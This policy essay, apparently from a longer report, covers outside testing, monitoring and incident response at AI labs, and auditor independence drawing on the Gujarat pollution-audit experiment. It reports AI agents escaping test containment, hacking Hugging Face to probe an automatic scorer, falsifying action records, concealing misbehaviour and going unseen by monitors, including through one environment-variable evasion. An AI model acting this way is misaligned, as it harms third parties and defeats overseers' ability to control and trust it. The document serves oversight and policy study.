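Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of transcripts and set up a team to challenge its own security assumptions. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may register a matching web address after the scenario is written. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Cutting off access makes the tests safer but less realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

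Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these rules. By default the model must run without internet access, and the evaluator must verify this before each evaluation. Evaluators should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each challenge is solvable, and run a live monitor that is given the exercise's limits and can stop the exercise.

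Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the false statement may lead the model to conclude that the real internet is part of the simulation.

Monitors need testing too. Anthropic tried an existing monitor that reviews transcripts after a run on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A vendor that bought a monitor like the older one and never tried it on a real failure could easily overestimate how much protection it provides.

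These checks take time, so labs that want them will have to either wait longer than Irregular's usual two or three days for results or pay for more staff and computing power.

Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the vendor's procedures, and Meta promised a full retrospective. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. It has since rebuilt its in-house environments to work offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. A vendor may not have a model that capable, but a lab could use its own models to test the vendor's environment before sending work there.

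The British institute, AISI, kept internet access as an option but now requires a justification for each use. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has also introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, with support from the NCSC. The institute resumed most of its testing around the end of September.

In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. It recommends verifying containment before restarting an agent, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so it applies to both a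 lab and its testing vendor. Their contract should still specify who will contact a victim and how soon.

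## Monitoring and incident response: what outsiders have been able to do

A lab monitors both the people who use its models and the AI agents that work inside the company. Outsiders can judge much of what users do by applying written rules, but they usually need inside knowledge to judge what the agents do.

### Who reads the alerts

OpenAI's privacy terms for business customers have allowed specialised contractors to view stored data, but only to check it for abuse. OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone. The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may alert the police if a reviewer finds an imminent threat. Neither document gives the number of reviewers or the share who are contractors, so it is unclear how much of the review work OpenAI has delegated.

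Anthropic seems to handle serious cases itself. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

A contractor could ban accounts under written rules, much as content moderators remove posts. Calling the police is harder to delegate, because a mistake may send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing fiction.

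In August 2026, OpenAI published a detailed plan for monitoring its own agents in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Software reads the agents' written reasoning and actions, and should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may stop the experiment. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The plan does not specify whether any of these people are contractors. OpenAI had also not yet settled which of its employees may make larger decisions, such as isolating systems, notifying victims and letting work resume, so it could hardly delegate those decisions to a vendor.

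Labs disclose little about how much of their agents' activity they monitor. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A coverage figure means little unless the lab says which activity it counted. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the stages of its monitoring in which software summarises alerts and people review them.

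### Outsiders who tested the monitors

In March 2026, METR spent three weeks reviewing Anthropic's agent monitoring after an Anthropic employee suggested it. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week review at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both reviews found weaknesses that the labs had not known about.

Charnock and colleagues report that METR described one of its findings at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A METR employee still learned enough to find it within three weeks. If a lab grants access, a skilled outsider can therefore quickly pick up some of the internal knowledge that supposedly keeps this work in-house.

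The review checked Anthropic's monitoring, but Anthropic did not delegate the monitoring itself. One person could cover only some of the systems, and METR's account mentions no test of what happens after an alert, including who reads it and how quickly they act. Labs also change their monitors often, so one review's findings can soon be out of date.

### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered more companies in less depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

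METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring measures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

An employee of one lab could not have written METR's report, because rival companies would not have shared their internal information with that person. METR partly gave up this advantage of being an outsider by trying not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR also depended on what the companies chose to share. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, so a reader cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left.

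Outside review can be even lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Reviewers who see only a lab's report can find gaps in the lab's reasoning, but they have to take most of its facts on trust.

### What OpenAI noticed before the break-in

The Hugging Face incident grew out of ExploitGym, a set of tests in which a model must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran the tests itself. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents that should have been isolated from one another began leaving messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the server this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging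 Face.

OpenAI's report shows that its staff had several earlier chances to stop the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | None described |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
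| 5 July | Staff investigating a server failure found that someone had gained administrator access | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests |
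| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among recovered files | Contacted Hugging Face and established the connection |

The on-call staff in June had the inside knowledge and authority that a vendor would have lacked, and they identified the message board. But in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. At Target, too, a warning reached people who could have acted on it but did not.

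OpenAI also needed an outsider's records to work out what had happened. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and that it had seen the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after learning exactly what the agents had done. Tests in which people invent new ways to evade the monitors, such as METR and Redwood's in October, are better evidence of how the monitors will handle the next incident.

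### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI brought in different outsiders for different parts of the response. OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike, a computer security company, had helped it from the early days to check its understanding of what the models did on the affected networks. Ordinary companies often outsource this kind of forensic work. METR and Redwood Research examined why the models behaved as they did, and no comparable industry exists for that work.

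*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. The investigators set out to answer seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they collaborated and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators therefore did not assess why staff had let the June run continue, which is probably the most important question about OpenAI's incident response.

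The investigators could not directly access the relevant data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for it. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it added an overlapping set of 1,196 from agents that had used the main message board. To see what was still missing, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Outsiders without direct access can use checks like this to avoid relying entirely on the lab's word.

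The investigators also could not query the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out resampling experiments like those Anthropic later ran on its own models.

The volume of evidence was another problem, since many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If a typical transcript had two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read it. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI.

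These agents were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. A different model might have been safer, at least for rechecking the main conclusions. Employees would have faced the same reading problem, so this weakness has little bearing on whether outsiders should do such work.

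### Two accounts of one attack

The two reports came out on 26 August, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. The reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI's report treats it as an attempt to find or steal the test solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers within hours of creating the message board, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

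The outsiders' explanation is more convincing, since agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. It also suggests a different remedy, because hiding the solutions better would help against theft but wouldn't stop a model from trying to deceive whoever checks its work.

The reports also seem to conflict over tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of an agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI may have meant that no agent managed to alter a log after the fact, and Wijk and colleagues didn't see that happen either. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's sentence would trust the records too much.

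Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the prompt the company had given the agents. The outside report does summarise the prompt, under which agents were to use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used another route.

### When a vendor sees the incident first

California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. From January 2027, New York's limit will be 72 hours. Both laws place the duty on the developer. Neither deadline leaves time for a full investigation. METR and Redwood, for example, published their findings 37 days after OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. A lab therefore has to base its report on early evidence and correct it later.

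Outside findings can still affect what a lab must report. California's definition of a critical incident includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It could therefore matter legally whether the agents were trying to deceive OpenAI's staff or only an automatic scorer. Both reports found that the scorer was the main target.

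New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is harder to apply when a vendor sees an incident first. Suppose a vendor notices an incident on Monday morning and tells the lab on Thursday morning. If the vendor's knowledge counts as the lab's, the deadline has already passed. If the 72 hours start only when the lab is told, the lab has until Sunday morning, and the state may learn of the incident six days after the vendor did. A lab could then gain time by using vendors that report slowly. Irregular took two days to tell OpenAI about the fault it had learned of from Anthropic, which would use up most of the 72 hours if a vendor's knowledge counts as the lab's.

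The lab should require a vendor to report suspicions to it within hours, without first deciding whether an incident is critical. The vendor may see only a strange connection in a log, while the lab knows which model made it and what else that model has done.

### Does this work have to stay inside?

Security is one of the better reasons to keep monitoring in-house. A list of ways to evade a lab's monitors would be valuable to an attacker, and attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues recommend having evaluators work on the lab's own premises and devices, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because evaluators still remember what they learned.

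OpenAI is building software that will stop a test if the staff it pages do not respond quickly. A lab willing to give software that authority could also give it to an outside team on the night shift, under agreed rules. Stopping a test by mistake wastes some computing time, whereas letting it continue by mistake may harm another company. Decisions to restart the work or retrain the model are harder to delegate because they depend on what the lab has repaired and how much risk it will accept.

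### Can a lab investigate itself?

OpenAI's own investigation produced embarrassing findings. It found that the company had missed warnings and that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine how that behaviour arose in training, so the public learned more about this from OpenAI than from them.

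OpenAI might not have published any of this without an outside victim. The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably have discovered the escape anyway, since the alert on 19 July came from activity on its own systems. But a lab that discovers a failure does not have to tell the public everything about it, and labs choose both which questions to investigate and which answers to publish.

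Outsiders invited by a lab can correct its account only within limits the lab accepts. Public officials have more power. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. The subpoena could in principle cover matters that METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. Officials would probably need help from people like the METR investigators to interpret what they received.

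Even a well-staffed outside investigation would need the lab's cooperation. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents and, ideally, to learn what happens when a developer leaves parts of that data out. For a frontier model, only the lab is likely to have the data and computing power for such an experiment. The lab also has to keep the evidence usable. METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, four days after the company stopped running the main model. Investigators already working at OpenAI could have asked it to keep one copy running in a sealed environment.

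## Payment, access and the right to publish

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

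### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires many of its more polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. Normally each plant picked and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. Fees were also often too low to cover proper measurements.

Duflo and colleagues left about half of 473 plants under this arrangement and changed it for the rest. They assigned auditors to this second group at random. Each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures agreed with the rechecks.

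Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Out of 100 such plants, auditors would pass 93 but only 41 would be within the limit, so at least 52 of the passes would be wrong. A plant that passed therefore had at least a 56% chance of exceeding the limit, compared with 59% for a plant picked at random, so the regulator learned little from a pass.

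The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors. In response, the plants cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall.

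The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

### How far an AI lab resembles a factory

Someone with the right instrument can repeat a smoke measurement in a few hours and compare it with a legal limit, but an AI assessor may have to judge whether a model would work against its developer. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show that even one careful organisation can get very different answers from the same runs. So if two assessors disagreed, that would not mean either was dishonest.

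Random assignment also works best when there are many qualified auditors. If only three groups can assess a lab, it will soon get the same one again, so each group has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Gujarat's plants also had to submit to audits, and their regulator could shut them down, but an AI lab can refuse most outside assessments, and a bad report may do no more than embarrass it.

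There is no public evidence that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute have all published findings that labs probably didn't welcome. But the Gujarat auditors weren't unusually bad people either, so trust in a favourable report on a lab should depend on how the lab chose its assessors and what it let them do.

### Who pays

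OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline payment. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though labs have given it access and tokens. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and desks.

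A promise that pay won't depend on results solves only part of the problem, because a lab can pay a harsh assessor in full and never hire it again. An auditor in Gujarat could likewise lose next year's contract. An assessor that works unpaid avoids that pressure but still needs the lab's permission to see anything that isn't public. For a group whose purpose is to find out what happens inside AI labs, losing access could be worse than losing a fee.

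Foundations and governments already fund much of the field. As with Gujarat's central pool, this money doesn't come from the company under scrutiny, but here the lab still picks the assessor. Labs could instead pay into a common fund whose managers would choose an assessor for each lab. The managers would need to know the field well enough to avoid sending a biology specialist to examine training records.

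### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues report that he called them key to verifying that labs follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

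Apollo Research was enthusiastic about the pledges but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a lab's decisions. It wants each assessment to start from the developer's specific safety claims, which the assessors then try to verify or refute. OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessments in the same month.

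The most visible outside work at Anthropic since the pledge is METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about AI that builds its own successors and prompted calls for new regulation. A lab that wanted only flattering reports would have had good reason to block this one. Still, Anthropic promised an ongoing arrangement, and a single assessment of one question falls well short of that.

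### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI is the better case to study because it and its assessors have published some of the terms they agreed. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that analyses the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

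Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) plans for a team of six people for four months. The team will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Evidence could refute any of these, so Apollo has clear claims to check. Cotra found that AI companies do not normally make such claims.

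METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts.) METR will set its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again. Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests, and intends to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

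Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug training and improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is therefore closer to a vendor than to an independent assessor. This is a good use of an outside firm, as long as nobody counts its reports as a check on OpenAI.

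The terms that Apollo and Transluce have disclosed differ in several ways from those that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| Question | OpenAI's pilots | Recommended terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the assessors? | OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team | Vetting, under terms agreed in advance that protect the assessors' independence |
| What may they see? | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more | Whatever comparable employees see, with a specific reason for any refusal |
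| Whom may they talk to? | Apollo: approved employees, and others once OpenAI is involved | The staff relevant to the assessment |
| What may the lab remove from reports? | Confidential information; Transluce may publish no results on internal-only models | Narrowly defined sensitive information |
| Where do disputes go? | Transluce: a contact at OpenAI, then executives and a board committee | The board or another oversight body, and in time a government body |

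OpenAI's right to approve staff has a precedent in nuclear inspections. States must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. A lab can likewise reasonably turn away someone who is about to join a competitor, but it could also use this right to exclude the people who assessed it most harshly last time. Letting the assessors publish the lab's reason for each rejection would make such exclusions more awkward.

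Critics of the pilots mostly object that this is not the access Altman promised. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak may have a grievance, but Transluce, which has an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, also writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

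### What the lab can remove

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it more control over what outsiders published. Excerpts it released in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing research from the work. They also classed the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's own terms as confidential, so an assessor bound by all these conditions could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to.

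METR (2026) disclosed in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. The report still describes a model that often cheated and tried to have evidence of misbehaviour concealed, so the approval process did not keep out this bad news, but readers can't know whether it kept out anything else. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

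The November pilots are an improvement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce may do the same, and will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Readers benefit a lot when assessors are allowed to mention a redaction. Suppose that 30% of systems have a serious flaw and that assessors find 80% of these flaws. If assessors can publish freely, a system with a clean report has about an 8% chance of a serious flaw. If the lab can remove every finding without disclosing it, all reports look clean and the chance stays at 30%.

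Now suppose the lab can still delete the flaw from the report, but the assessors may add a sentence saying so whenever a deletion affects their conclusions. If the sentence is absent, the chance of a flaw is again about 8%. Some deletions will be innocent, so suppose the sentence also appears in a tenth of the reports where the assessors found no flaw. If the sentence is present, the chance of a flaw is then 78%. The public still wouldn't know what the flaw was, but journalists, customers and regulators would know to ask about it.

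This only helps if the assessors are allowed to publish something about the system. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models, and OpenAI's internal models carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

Transluce will also document the conditions it worked under, using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare conditions across labs and notice when a lab made them stricter after a harsh report.

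### Talking to employees

The people who build a lab's safety systems often know where the gaps are but may not have written them down. They may tell an on-site assessor things they would not put in a formal document, including concerns they have not raised with managers. Charnock and colleagues list this among the risks to the lab, but for the public it is one of the best reasons to have assessors on site.

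OpenAI's terms make such conversations harder. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

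Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable because an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But if an employee warns of something that does not appear in the records, Apollo can publish the warning only if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

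OpenAI's employees already had a reason to be careful. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers it accused of passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) names the researchers as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, links all three to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research.

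A week later, the three researchers published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, TechCrunch reported. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had previously been integral to working at OpenAI. The company replied that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the researchers maintain that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs.

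Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing exactly what the researchers shared. The researchers' former colleagues may well talk less to assessors whoever is right, especially if they are unsure what counts as confidential. A lab that wants its assessors to hear bad news could give employees a written rule on what they may tell an assessor, and promise not to punish anyone who follows it.

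### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public less than three weeks after announcing their pilot. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and an attempt to influence a decision while the two organisations were still in talks.

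If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo cannot properly assess the claims it set out to test. An assessor can't tell from one model's training records whether other models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Even a claim about training requires evidence from more than one stage. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which the share of cases where OpenAI's o3 remarked on being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning. An assessor who saw only the early part of that run would have missed the change.

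Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to support the claims and less than OpenAI had announced in November. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms did not meet Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, perhaps hoping that a modest pilot would lead to a better one.

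Chen's reference to "initial" access leaves room for OpenAI to widen it. But Apollo has only four months, so a month of talks may use up a quarter of its time even if it gets everything it wants. Apollo had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If the contract had kept its terms confidential, the public might have learned of the dispute only from a thin report next spring, or not at all.

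### Why deeper access gives the lab more control

An evaluator doesn't need permission to test a public model. METR has assessed several DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement and could publish whatever it found. But it could not learn from those models how the companies use or supervise their models internally.

METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring shows how much more METR can discover from inside a lab than from outside. METR found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made Anthropic's software misclassify its agents' activity, so monitors were much less likely to see that activity. But METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, and a lab has a legitimate reason to delay or redact a report of such a flaw, since anyone who read the details before the flaw was fixed could exploit it.

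When a lab gives an assessor more access, more of the assessor's report consists of facts that the lab may ask it to remove. The assessor also depends more on being invited back. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant as a client could seek work at hundreds of others, but an assessor of frontier AI has only a handful of labs to study. Deeper access therefore makes a report better informed but also gives the lab more influence over it, and readers may find it hard to judge which effect is larger.

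In other industries, the law helps to resolve this conflict. American bank examiners have a legal right to inspect the banks they supervise, so a bank cannot keep out an examiner who criticised it last year. Certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they examined. Because the rules apply to every bank, no bank gains an advantage by being secretive.

A lab that volunteers for assessment takes risks that its more secretive rivals avoid. Assessors may find something embarrassing, and a court may demand their records. Charnock and colleagues note that an American court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest that labs could have a right to withdraw before the findings are published, which might persuade more of them to take part. This right would also let labs keep the most important findings from being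 published, so any lab that withdraws should at least have to say so publicly.

Most of their recommendations instead take decisions away from the lab. They want assessors to work at the lab continuously, with a right to any information they request unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse. Assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep editorial control of it. The lab would then publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board.

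A permanent presence would give a lab less power over its assessors, because a lab that hosts a series of six-week pilots can decide after each one whether to invite the same people back. Regular publication would also help, since readers would notice a missing report. However, assessors who work beside a lab's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do. Replacing some of them each year would reduce this risk, but the replacements would have to learn the lab's systems.

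Labs could copy Gujarat's rechecks more easily than its random assignment. Apollo and METR both plan to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's training. OpenAI could let each of them draw its own random sample from the same training run and publish its findings before seeing the other's. They might honestly interpret the same evidence differently, but if only one reported a serious problem, readers would know to examine the other's reasons for not reporting it.
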